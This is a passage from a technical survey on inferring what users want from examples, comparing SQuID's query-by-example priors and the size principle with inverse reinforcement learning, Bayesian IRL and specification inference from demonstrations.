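Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity by whether demonstrations in other environments could resolve them. "Representational" ambiguity covers rescaled rewards and the all-zero reward, which no environment can rule out. "Experimental" ambiguity covers everything that a suitable new environment would resolve. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Either x is the only square with a reward, or another square, y, has a smaller reward and happens to lie on the way. Moving the walls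 reveals that the agent wants y as well, and a further maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

If the observer can set up any environment at all, surprisingly few are enough. Amin and Singh's method has two stages:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose, in each pair, whether to stay or switch to the other state. The preferred states go on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one is left. A similar tournament finds the worst state.
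2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds after each answer, halving the range each time, until staying and gambling are about equally good. The odds at that point give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best.

One environment can present these choices for all the states at once. With 100 states, each tournament takes seven rounds, and seven halvings fix each reward to within 1 per cent of the scale. About 21 environments are therefore enough, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh admit that such control over an agent's surroundings is unrealistic. They also tested a more limited observer, who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 maze where one square has a reward of 10 and five have a reward of 1. The best method that used a single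 maze misjudged some square by more than 5. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), uses several tasks to learn rewards that carry over to new ones.

Soft-optimal demonstrators make a reward function easier to infer, because their choices also show the strength of a preference. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations in two environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward function up to an added constant, provided the environments differ enough. With 100 states and four actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown state values, which is normally plenty, but some of the equations may be redundant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the reward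 into the same new function, because the demonstrations then fit either function. Cao and colleagues add that when the environments differ only slightly, small errors in estimating the policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Assumptions can take the place of a second environment. Econometricians often assume that one action in every state has a known reward. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, this "anchor" action is replacing the engine, at a known cost. Kang shows that these anchors are enough to recover all the other rewards. If the assumed value is wrong, the recovered reward will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but it will be a shaped version of the true reward and may fail in other environments. Adversarial IRL, a popular machine-learning method, is meant to separate the score it learns into reward and potential. According to Kang, it removes the ambiguity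 only if the reward depends on the state alone, each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum.

### Goals and biases

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the demonstrator turns goals into actions. Real people make mistakes, and allowing for them enlarges the feasible set. One of Lazzati and Metelli's definitions covers a demonstrator who may fall short of the best policy by up to a fixed amount. In the example with three features, if the chosen path may be up to one unit worse than the alternative, the first demonstration leaves 23 of the 26 candidates instead of 17.

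That still assumes a limit on how badly the demonstrator performs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner produces the observed policy from that reward function.

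Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because some planner simply produces that policy whatever the reward. So if a person steers the coffee round the laptop, all of the following fit:

- The person wants nothing and just moves this way.
- At each moment, the person wants to make exactly the movement they are making, and never thinks ahead.
- The person hates every movement they make, and always picks the worst one available.
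- The person wants coffee on the laptop, and plans in a way that reliably defeats this goal.

More demonstrations don't help, since the argument already allows the observer to know what the person would do in every state. The observer can't play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever policy a system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible regret. (Regret is the value lost compared with the best policy.)

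The natural response is that these explanations are silly and that a system should prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. They argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes very little code. Any compatible pair therefore provides a program for the person's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
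2. The first three explanations above need only that program and a few extra lines. They are therefore among the simplest pairs there are.
3. A realistic pair also has to specify where the person's actions fall short of their goals, and by how much. The policy alone doesn't contain this information, so a realistic pair is longer.
4. Reversing both the goals and the planner of a realistic pair takes only a couple of minus signs. This gives the fourth explanation, which is about as simple as the realistic one.

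The argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language, one in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that one could design a language in which a single symbol describes the correct pair. But the designer would already have to know that pair. Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. If running time also counts toward complexity, the first explanation stays about as simple as before, and so do the second and third if planners can read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the first three explanations, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

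The third step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. Their evidence is that human bias is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic pair would have to include such details. People also disagree, both across cultures and within them, about which choices are irrational. This evidence shows that human judgments about bias are complicated, but it doesn't show that those judgments add much to a full description of human behaviour. The shortest description of what people do may well list their goals and biases, in which case the realistic pair would be about as short as the silly ones.

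Even then, simplicity would not clearly favour the realistic pair. Two pairs that are "about as short" as each other could still differ by, say, 20 bits, and a prior that halves with each extra bit would then favour the shorter pair by about a million to one. But the argument does not show which pair would be shorter, and a different programming language could reverse the order.

People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough to infer someone's goals. One common normative assumption is that mistakes are random, which is a poor fit for people who repeatedly make the same mistake.

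An observer could also look at how a person decides. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand. She may want to win money and think that she has the better cards. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and judge from his confidence that he will. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see the procedure in her head, and knew what its parts stood for, could tell which goal she had. Watching her in other games would help in practice, but only because observers already assume a good deal about how people think.

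The argument also applies to QBE. If users might type the names of people they want to leave out, someone who types the names of two data-management researchers could be asking for everyone except data-management researchers. Nobody worries about this because the assumption that users type names they want is simple, nearly always true and easy to check against the results. No assumption this simple and accurate describes how people steer a robot arm, let alone how they run their lives.

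### When the ambiguity is harmless

A system doesn't always need to know the exact reward function. Skalse and colleagues propose a test of whether the remaining ambiguity matters for a given purpose. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) whatever someone wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

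for every pair of reward functions. In other words, whenever the data can't separate two functions, they must give the same result.

In the case with 26 candidates, two demonstrations left three objectives that disagreed only about the mug. These objectives pass the test for any choice between paths that hold the mug equally level, but fail it when one path tilts the mug more. Likewise, two queries that return the same rows today pass the test for a single search but not for a saved search.

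Unlimited demonstrations from a soft-optimal person are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, since the shaping they leave open doesn't change that policy. They may not be enough if the robot has to work in a different environment. Rankings of whole paths that don't show how much better one path is than another may not be enough even in the same environment if outcomes are uncertain. If the detour is best, the table edge second and the laptop route worst, the ranking doesn't determine whether a guaranteed trip along the edge is better than an even chance of the other two.

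Skalse and colleagues apply the test to unlimited data and assume that the system has the right model of the demonstrator, though they admit this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. Lazzati and Metelli object that the test is often hard to carry out and gives only a yes or a no, so it counts a slightly tilted mug and a soaked laptop equally as failures. They instead measure the largest loss each option could cause under any reward function in the feasible set, and choose the option for which that loss is smallest.

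The table compares what examples leave open about a query with what demonstrations leave open about an objective.

| | Query from example rows | Objective from demonstrations | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Removes queries that miss a row | Removes rewards under which the behaviour is not optimal | Yes |
| A feature that never varies | Stays open | Stays open | Yes |
| Hypothesis that fits everything | Query with no conditions | All-zero reward, if ties are allowed | Yes |
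| Negative evidence | Only if the user rules rows out | Implied by the actions not taken | No: demonstrations give more |
| Harmless differences | Different wording of the same query | Rescaling; potential shaping, while conditions stay the same | Partly |
| After a change of conditions | Queries may disagree about new or altered rows | Rewards may disagree even about situations already demonstrated | Partly: worse for objectives |
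| Errors by the principal | Occasional wrong rows | Systematic biases that simplicity alone cannot separate from goals | No: much worse for objectives |

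## How does a system pick one query out of the many that fit?

Eight queries can fit the same three typed names, but the user expects one list of results. SQuID chooses the query with the highest posterior probability. *Example-Driven Query Intent Discovery* (Fariha and Meliou, 2019) introduced the model behind this choice, and Fariha and colleagues described it more fully in 2026.

### How SQuID scores a query

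For the three funny actors, the model works as follows:

1. SQuID finds the column that contains all the examples and forms a base query, which here returns everybody in the table of people. If an example is ambiguous, SQuID takes the reading that has most in common with the others. The film database has four films called *Titanic*, and if the user also types *Pulp Fiction* and *The Matrix*, SQuID picks the one from 1997.
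2. It lists the properties that all the examples share and turns each into a filter, a condition that it could add to the base query. The database stores some properties directly, such as nationality. SQuID has to count others, such as the number of comedies someone has appeared in, and it does this in advance so that users don't have to wait.
3. It gives each filter the tightest bounds that fit the examples. Three people aged 45, 50 and 52 produce the filter "aged 45 to 52".
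4. It looks up each filter's selectivity, ψ, which is the share of the base query's rows that pass the filter. If half the people in the database are men, the filter "male" has a ψ of 0.5. (Confusingly, a more selective filter has a lower ψ.)
5. It decides whether to keep each filter.

The last step compares two explanations for the shared property. If the user intended the filter, all n examples were bound to pass it, so the probability of the shared property is 1. If the user didn't intend it, the model treats the examples as random rows from the base query, and the probability that all of them pass is about ψⁿ. Let p be the prior probability that the user intended the filter. SQuID keeps the filter if

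p > (1 − p) × ψⁿ

and drops it in a tie. Fariha and colleagues prove that these separate decisions add up to the most probable query under their model. With 20 filters, SQuID therefore makes 20 comparisons instead of scoring a million queries. The model assumes that filters are independent of one another, which, as they acknowledge, may not be true.

A base value of 0.1 for p worked best on average in their tests. At that value, the number of examples that SQuID needs before it keeps a filter depends on how common the property is:

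| Share of rows with the property | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 10 |
| 90% | 21 |
| 99% | 219 |

If half the people in the film database are men, three male comedians aren't quite enough for SQuID to add the filter "male", because 0.9 × 0.5³ is about 0.11, just above 0.1. A fourth male comedian lowers the figure to about 0.06, so SQuID adds the filter and excludes every actress from the results. That would be a mistake if the user had simply thought of four men first.

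### What the prior does

Under this rule, a user who typed Dan Suciu and Sam Madden would get back every academic in the excerpt if the data-management filter had a prior of 0.1. With equal priors, the query for data-management researchers scored 1, against about 0.18 for the query for all academics. With the lower prior, the comparison is 0.1 against 0.9 × 0.18, or about 0.17. A third data-management researcher would reverse the result, but the excerpt contains only three, so the user would have to type the whole answer. In a full database, data management would be one field among many. If fewer than a tenth of academics worked on it, one name would be enough for SQuID to choose the filter.

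With equal priors (p = 0.5), the rule keeps every filter with a ψ below 1, which means every shared property that excludes anyone. The system would always choose the narrowest query that fits, even after one example. SQuID can return a broader query only because its prior is weighted against filters.

Three factors can lower p further. The first penalises filters that cover much of an attribute's range, because someone who asks for an age group probably has a narrow one in mind. If ages run from 1 to 100, a filter for ages 41 to 45 covers 5 per cent of the range and one for ages 41 to 90 covers 50 per cent. Above a chosen threshold, the penalty grows with a power of the coverage, and Fariha and colleagues found that a power of about 2 worked well. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the wider age filter covers five times the threshold, so its prior is divided by 5², which reduces it from 0.1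 to 0.004.

The other two factors apply to properties that SQuID has to count, and either can set p to zero. One removes weak associations, such as having appeared in a single comedy. The other removes counts that don't stand out from related ones. If everyone in the examples has appeared in at least 30 comedies and 25 science-fiction films but only a handful of films in any other genre, the user probably had those two genres in mind. If they have each appeared in 12 comedies and about ten films in every other genre, the user was probably not thinking about genre.

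These are sensible guesses about what people look for, but they are still guesses. A user may well want everyone over 40.

### The size principle

SQuID's ψⁿ also follows from a more general rule in the psychology of concept learning. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), considers a learner who sees n examples drawn at random from a hidden set. If a hypothesis h covers |h| items, each draw has a probability of 1/|h|, so

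P(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

provided that h contains all the examples. Otherwise the probability is 0. This is the size principle: smaller sets that contain all the examples gain on larger ones, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

To get from here to SQuID's rule, suppose the base query returns K rows and k of them pass a filter. The n examples have probability 1/Kⁿ under the base query and 1/kⁿ under the filtered one. Dividing the first by the second gives (k/K)ⁿ, where k/K is the filter's selectivity, ψ. For the two academics, (k/K)ⁿ is the 0.18 used above.

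The size principle and SQuID's rule can disagree when properties overlap, because SQuID considers each filter separately. Suppose a database has 1,000 people, of whom 500 are American. Ten people have more than 40 comedies, and nine of those are American. Once the query contains the comedy filter, adding "American" only cuts the result from ten people to nine. The size principle uses a factor of 0.9 for each example, so with a prior of 0.1 it needs 21 examples to justify the nationality filter. SQuID uses 0.5, the share of Americans in the whole database, and adds the filter after four examples. The user loses only one person, though a saved query might lose more later.

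### Do people follow the size principle?

Tenenbaum tested it with the "number game". Eight people saw numbers under 100 that fitted a hidden rule and rated how likely other numbers were to fit it. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with 8 a little higher than 9 and 17 a little higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated almost every number near 0 or 1, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples and dropped below one half about two or three beyond the outermost example.

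The size principle accounts for the jump to powers of two. There are seven powers of two up to 100, counting 1, and 50 even numbers, so a single example favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 7 to 1, and four examples favour it by about 2,600 to 1. But the same calculation favours "powers of two except 4 and 32" over all the powers of two by nearly 4 to 1, because that set also fits and is smaller. Only the prior can exclude it. Tenenbaum's model leaves out such contrived sets because its 5,083 hypotheses are all either familiar arithmetical properties or unbroken ranges of numbers.

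To predict whether a new number belongs, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number, rather than choosing a single hypothesis. Its predictions explained 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle explained 74 per cent, and one that always picked the smallest set that fitted explained 47 per cent. Tenenbaum found the same ranking of the three versions in an experiment with made-up words. People who saw one dalmatian called a "blicket" extended the word to similar animals to varying degrees, but those who saw three dalmatians mostly restricted it to dalmatians.

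Ranges of values, such as ages, pose a slightly different problem, because a system has to decide how far a range extends beyond the examples. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum showed six people 216 screens of dots each. Each dot stood for the insulin and cholesterol levels of a healthy person, and participants drew a rectangle around what they thought were all the healthy levels. They left a wider margin when the dots were far apart and a narrower one when there were more dots. A learner that always chooses the smallest fit would leave no margin, and one that ignores the size principle would leave the same margin every time.

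In the simplest version of Tenenbaum's model, the margin on each side for n dots is

margin = spread of the dots × (2^(1/(n − 1)) − 1)

This margin is the full distance between the dots when there are two, 41 per cent of the spread for three and 8 per cent for ten. People's margins fitted better when the model also included a prior for the typical size of a range. SQuID leaves no margin. For three people aged 45, 50 and 52, the formula gives a margin of about three years on either side, while SQuID uses the range 45 to 52. Fariha and colleagues say that the tightest bounds worked well in practice, but with so few examples such bounds are likely to leave out people the user wants.

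Both experiments were small, and later tests of the principle are less clear-cut. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, used ratings of how similar people find pairs of things, such as a zebra and a lion. If the principle holds, the amount a shared feature adds to similarity (its weight) should be inversely proportional to the number of things that have it (its size). The correlation between size and weight was negative in 36 of 37 datasets, as predicted, with averages between about −0.4 and −0.6. But the strength of the effect varied widely, even between nearly identical sets of fruit, and they could not explain why. They also describe earlier work by Navarro and Perfors that derives the same pattern without random sampling, so the correlations don't show that people assume examples are random.

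*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) raises a more serious doubt in its analysis of the number game. Using a public dataset of human answers to 255 sets of one to four numbers, Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far each version of the Bayesian model diverged from people's answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The standard model scored 0.36, and removing the size principle improved this slightly, to 0.33. Adjusting the full model's prior to favour arithmetical rules lowered its score to 0.30, but Bazigaran and Sohn did not make the same adjustment to the version without the size principle, so the 0.30 and 0.33 aren't directly comparable.

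Removing other parts of the model increased the divergence far more, to 0.66 without the prior and to 0.60 when the model used only its single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging. So with one to four examples, people's answers depended mainly on which concepts they found natural and on keeping several of them in mind.

The size principle still seems to matter in particular cases. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same dataset of 606 participants and found that people who saw 93, 43, 83 and 53 strongly favoured "ends in 3" over "odd". The Bayesian model in *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023), which includes the principle, had an average correlation of 0.90 with people's judgments about new visual concepts. But the reduced versions of that model left out other components rather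 than the size principle, so the result is only weak evidence about the principle itself.

SQuID picks one query, much like the version that picked one hypothesis and matched people poorly. For a single search, the system could reasonably average over the queries instead, ranking each person in the database by the total probability of the queries that return them. An American man with more than 40 comedies would come first, since all eight queries return him, and a British woman with as many comedies would come lower but still appear. Averaging is less useful to someone who wants to save a query, because they can't tell from a ranked list which condition to apply next month.

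### How well does SQuID find the intended query?

Fariha and colleagues tested SQuID on 41 queries: 16 on a film database, five on computer-science publications and 20 on census data. For each query, they gave SQuID some rows of the correct answer and compared its results with the full answer. With about five examples, SQuID achieved high precision (the share of returned rows that belong to the answer) and high recall (the share of the answer that it returned) on most queries. On the census data, a general machine-learning method that also works from positive examples needed more than 70 per cent of the answer as examples to do as well.

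The rule explains some of the slower cases. Two queries were for films from the USA that also met other conditions. American films are common in the database, so SQuID needed more examples before it included the country as a filter, and until then it returned too many films. Another query was for films directed by Clint Eastwood. He also acted in many of them, so the first few examples often all had him in the cast, which the query didn't require. Few films in the database feature him as an actor, so SQuID keeps this filter until the user gives an example that he directed but didn't act in.

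SQuID could not find the query for actors who had appeared in more than ten Russian films released after 2010, however many examples it was given. It can express "more than ten Russian films" and "more than ten films released after 2010", but it can't require the same films to meet both conditions, so it returned a broader query. In a separate test, Fariha and colleagues gave SQuID the complete answer to each of the 16 film queries and set its parameters to favour more filters. It found a query with exactly the right results in 11 cases, came very close in four, and clearly failed only on the Russian-film query.

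The settings of the prior also matter. When looking for Canadian actresses born after 1970, SQuID missed the condition that they had appeared in at least one film, because its prior rejects weak associations. Lowering the threshold would fix this query but add coincidental conditions to others. A low base prior improved the results for some film queries and worsened them for others. The recommended values worked best on average in these experiments, so they may work less well on a new database.

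In all these tests, the correct answer came from a known SQL query. To test vaguer requests, Fariha and colleagues used published lists of 211 funny actors, 165 science-fiction films from the 2000s and 30 prolific database researchers, and drew random examples from each list. Recall rose quickly with more examples, but precision stayed low, partly because the lists tend to leave out less well-known people who would otherwise qualify. There may also be no SQL query that captures who is funny.

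The user study better shows what happens when people choose the examples. Each of the 35 students did four tasks, two with SQuID and two by writing SQL. Two tasks had fairly clear answers (Disney films and Marvel films) and two were subjective (funny actors and strong, muscular actors). Fariha and colleagues found that SQuID saved an average of about 200 seconds and four attempts per task. Its precision was higher for all four tasks, though the difference for Marvel films was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

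The gain in overall accuracy came mainly from the subjective tasks. Fariha and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score, on which SQuID was far ahead for funny actors and for strong actors but not significantly ahead for Disney (p = 0.15) or Marvel (p = 0.72). The SQL that students wrote for the subjective tasks often returned huge numbers of people, such as every actor in the database, which gave it higher recall than SQuID but precision close to zero. SQuID has an advantage on these tasks because it can take a threshold, such as 40 comedies, from the examples, whereas someone writing SQL has to invent one.

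Even so, 19 of the 35 students said they would rather use SQL, and only 11 preferred SQuID. They were taking a database course and didn't see the query SQuID had inferred. Their satisfaction also didn't correlate with the accuracy of their results. In separate interviews with seven graduate students, several could hardly recognise the names in their results, which makes a wrong query hard to notice. Six of the seven preferred a short list with few errors to a complete list with many, so a system that adds one filter too many may disappoint them less than one that adds too few.

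### Priors for programs

In programming by example, the choice depends even more on the prior. The user supplies both the input and the output, and any program that turns "Dan Suciu" into "Suciu" produces that output with certainty. The likelihood is therefore 1 for every program that fits and 0 for the rest. The size principle doesn't help, because the user didn't draw "Suciu" at random from a set of possible outputs. Another example can rule out programs that fail on it, but it can't change how the remaining programs rank against each other.

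A PBE system therefore needs a ranking function, which scores each program by how likely a user is to want it. Engineers can write one by hand. For instance, a rule that penalises arbitrary numbers would rank "take the last word" above "take the last five characters". They can also train one on tasks with known solutions, so that the correct program tends to come first. A learned ranking can pick up preferences that nobody thought to write down, but it will reflect the tasks in its training data. A user who wants the last five characters, perhaps of a product code, may have to supply an extra example to overrule the ranking.

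SQuID's prior is hand-made. Apart from its penalties, it gives every filter the same starting value, although people who search for academics presumably care about research fields more often than about gender. Fariha and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn from logs of earlier use. This could give filters different starting values, at least for databases that many people search.

### Language models as priors

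Language models could provide such a prior without logs, since their training text contains much evidence about how people group things. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) tests this on the number game. Codex receives the instructions and the example numbers, then proposes English descriptions of the hidden rule. A much smaller model scores how probable each description is as text, and this score serves as the prior. "Powers of two" should score much higher than "97 and 16". With 50 to 100 proposed descriptions, this prior fit human judgments decently without any adjustment.

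The method doesn't need a designer to list the 5,083 hypotheses in advance. A rule such as "odd numbers, but also 16" can be a candidate if the model proposes it. But the system can't choose a rule that the model never proposes, which is another form of the Russian films problem. A phrase can also be common in text without being a common request.

It may be safer to calculate the likelihood separately than to ask a language model for the final answer. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, a few numbers or cities and asked whether another item belonged. They found no strong evidence that the models moved towards the smallest category as the number of examples grew. When the prompt also listed each item's properties, the models began to do so, and GPT-4o's answers on the number task came close to people's. Those models are now old, and newer ones may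 not need the properties listed. But a database can easily count exactly, so a language model could estimate how likely a user is to care about nationality while the database supplies the share of people who are American.

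## Can a prior pick out the demonstrator's objective in the same way?

SQuID chooses a query by multiplying a prior by a likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had applied the same rule to reward functions twelve years earlier, in 2007. Their expert resembles the soft-optimal demonstrator, and takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

exp(α × Q*(s, a))

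where Q*(s, a) is the value of a if the expert acts perfectly afterwards, and α measures how far the system trusts the expert to choose well. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its actions.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a system with no knowledge of the rewards, and a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, for the many tasks in which most states hardly matter. For tasks that involve reaching a goal, they propose a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. For adventure games, they built a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring situations, since it makes little difference whether a door is locked once the player has the treasure.

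When two reward functions differ only by potential shaping, they give every demonstration the same likelihood, so only the prior can favour one over the other. For example, no demonstration can show whether the route over the laptop has rewards of −5 and 0 or of +4 and −10. A Laplacian prior that halves with each unit of reward, positive or negative, favours the first pair by 2⁹, or 512 to 1, because the absolute values of its rewards add up to 5 rather than 14. It would favour the first pair just as strongly if the second were the true one.

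SQuID returns its single most probable query. Ramachandran and Amir advise against choosing a reward function this way, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. They prove that a robot minimises its expected loss by averaging the reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. Averaging queries produces a ranked list, which gives the user no condition to save, but an average of reward functions is itself a reward function. In the case with 26 candidates, two demonstrations left three objectives, which gave the level mug a weight of −1, 0 or +1. If all three are equally probable, the average weight is 0 and the robot ignores the mug. No other policy does better on average, but the robot may still spill the person's coffee.

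For years, the computation Bayesian IRL required limited it to small problems. Ramachandran and Amir's experiments went up to 1,000 states. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes the first Bayesian IRL method that learns from raw pixels, tested on tasks including two Atari games.

### From actions to whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They look for a distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour, such as the number of left turns or miles of motorway. Many distributions do, so they take the one with the most entropy, which shows no preference beyond what the match requires. With a factor β for how reliably the demonstrator finds good paths, the result is

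P(τ | r) = exp(β·R(τ)) ÷ (sum of exp(β·R) over all paths)

where τ is a path and R(τ) its total reward under r. Paths with equal rewards are therefore equally probable.

That isn't always true of the action-by-action model. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. At the first junction the driver sees two equally good roads and takes each one half the time, so the route that branches off alone gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. The probabilities can be different on the way back, even though the routes are the same.

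Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Given the start and end of a trip, the path model's most probable route matched the driver's route for 78.8 per cent of the distance, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action model and 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The choice between paths and actions made a small difference here, but it matters more for the comparison with queries.

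### The size principle in demonstrations

Suppose an objective is simply a set G of acceptable paths, each with a reward of 1, while every other path has a reward of 0. If there are N paths in all and |G| of them are acceptable, the probability of any one acceptable path is

e^β ÷ (|G| × e^β + N − |G|)

As β grows, the N − |G| unacceptable paths have a negligible effect and the probability tends to 1/|G|, which is the size principle. Here it follows from assuming that the demonstrator is competent and doesn't care which acceptable path they take, whereas for queries it rested on assuming that users pick rows at random from the wanted set.

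Real demonstrators make mistakes, which weakens the effect. Take 100 possible paths, and compare an objective that accepts 10 of them with one that accepts 50, including those 10. A demonstration that satisfies both favours the narrow objective by 5 to 1 if the demonstrator never errs. At β = 2, its probability is about 0.045 under the narrow objective and 0.018 under the broad one, which is only 2.6 to 1. The difference compounds over several demonstrations:

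| β | Odds for the narrow objective after one demonstration | After five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2 | 2.6 to 1 | 110 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.7 to 1 | 2,400 to 1 |
| No errors | 5 to 1 | 3,125 to 1 |

Noise also makes the evidence easier to reverse. With perfect demonstrators, one path that only the broad objective accepts would rule out the narrow one. At β = 2, such a path counts against the narrow objective by 2.9 to 1, slightly more than one good demonstration counts in its favour.

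### Tasks with a pass or a fail

Some researchers infer objectives of this yes-or-no kind, which they call specifications. Their work is the closest that learning from demonstrations comes to QBE. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses a grid on which a robot has to reach a yellow tile to recharge and must never touch red tiles, which are lava. If the robot steps on a blue tile, it gets wet and has to dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. The robot starts with the rules about recharging and lava, and has to infer the rule about drying from five demonstrations.

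Their likelihood depends on how often the demonstrator satisfies the specification and how often a robot acting at random would. A successful demonstration has a weight equal to the first rate divided by the second. Suppose the demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and random actions satisfy a narrow specification 10 per cent of the time and a broad one 50 per cent of the time. The weights are 0.9/0.1 = 9 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the odds are again 5 to 1 in favour of the narrow specification, even though the demonstrator sometimes fails.

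This differs from the 2.6 to 1 above because the two calculations treat failure differently. With a fixed β, the demonstrator fails more often at narrow tasks. At β = 2, it satisfies the objective with 10 acceptable paths 45 per cent of the time and the one with 50 acceptable paths 88 per cent of the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead estimate the success rate from the demonstrations. If every demonstration satisfies both specifications, the estimate is 100 per cent for both, and the size principle applies in full. People probably do fail more often at narrow tasks, so with only a few demonstrations this method may favour the narrow specification too strongly.

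When all n demonstrations succeed, each specification gets a weight of 1 divided by the nth power of its random success rate. SQuID's filter rule uses selectivity in the same way. A database can count the rows that pass a filter, but computing exactly how often random actions satisfy a specification is, in general, an extremely hard counting problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used simulation for rough estimates and a compact encoding of the grid for exact values. Their program searched 930 candidate specifications in about 95 seconds and found the right rule, which was never to recharge while wet.

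They gave all the candidates essentially equal priors. As a result, when the demonstrations satisfy both a specification and a stricter version of it, the stricter one always scores at least as well. SQuID behaves in much the same way when its priors are equal. The short grammar that generated their 930 candidates took the place of a prior, because it excluded most of the contrived rules that would have fitted the demonstrations even more tightly.

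*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extends a method the group introduced in 2018, and cites Tenenbaum's size principle as the inspiration for its likelihood. A specification in this system combines conditions that must always hold, subtasks the demonstrator must complete, and orderings between subtasks. Each extra condition doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies all of them. This is equivalent to SQuID's rule with a selectivity of one half for every filter. The likelihood is easy to compute, but it gives the same credit to a condition that almost any behaviour would satisfy as to one that hardly any would.

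They compared the size-based likelihood with one that ignores size and depends only on whether a demonstration fits the specification. In a simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The size-based likelihood was better at finding the complete specification, while the other tended to favour simple specifications that fitted every demonstration but left out much of the task. The prior also mattered. One that favoured long chains of ordered steps came closer to the true specification with few demonstrations, but still missed some of the required orderings after 30. A less biased prior recovered the exact specification given enough demonstrations.

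Shah and colleagues also had six people set a dinner table, for a total of 71 demonstrations. The true rules were to keep clear of the centrepiece, put out the right pieces, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior that favoured long chains, the most probable specification after all 71 demonstrations had one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon, as it had in 67 of them. Nobody required this, though a robot that obeyed the rule would still set the table correctly. The derivation of the size principle assumed that demonstrators choose freely among acceptable paths, but people have habits. More demonstrations from people with the same habit would only add support for the false rule.

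Later work makes the search practical for larger problems. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) handles candidate classes that may be infinite by splitting the problem into a series of smaller ones, each of which is to find a specification that fits a set of labelled examples. Database researchers solve the same kind of problem when they fit queries to labelled rows.

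### A language model as the prior

A designer's priors are mostly about the general shape of a reward function, such as how many states matter. Hwang and colleagues' system, Masked IRL, gets a more specific prior from a language model. Each demonstration comes with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o uses the instruction and a description of the scene to mark which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state are relevant. For this instruction, an accurate mask keeps only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

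During training, Masked IRL randomly changes each number marked irrelevant and penalises the reward function if its score changes. The reward function can still use such a number if the demonstrations provide enough evidence that it matters. If the system deleted these numbers instead, a single wrong mark would hide something important.

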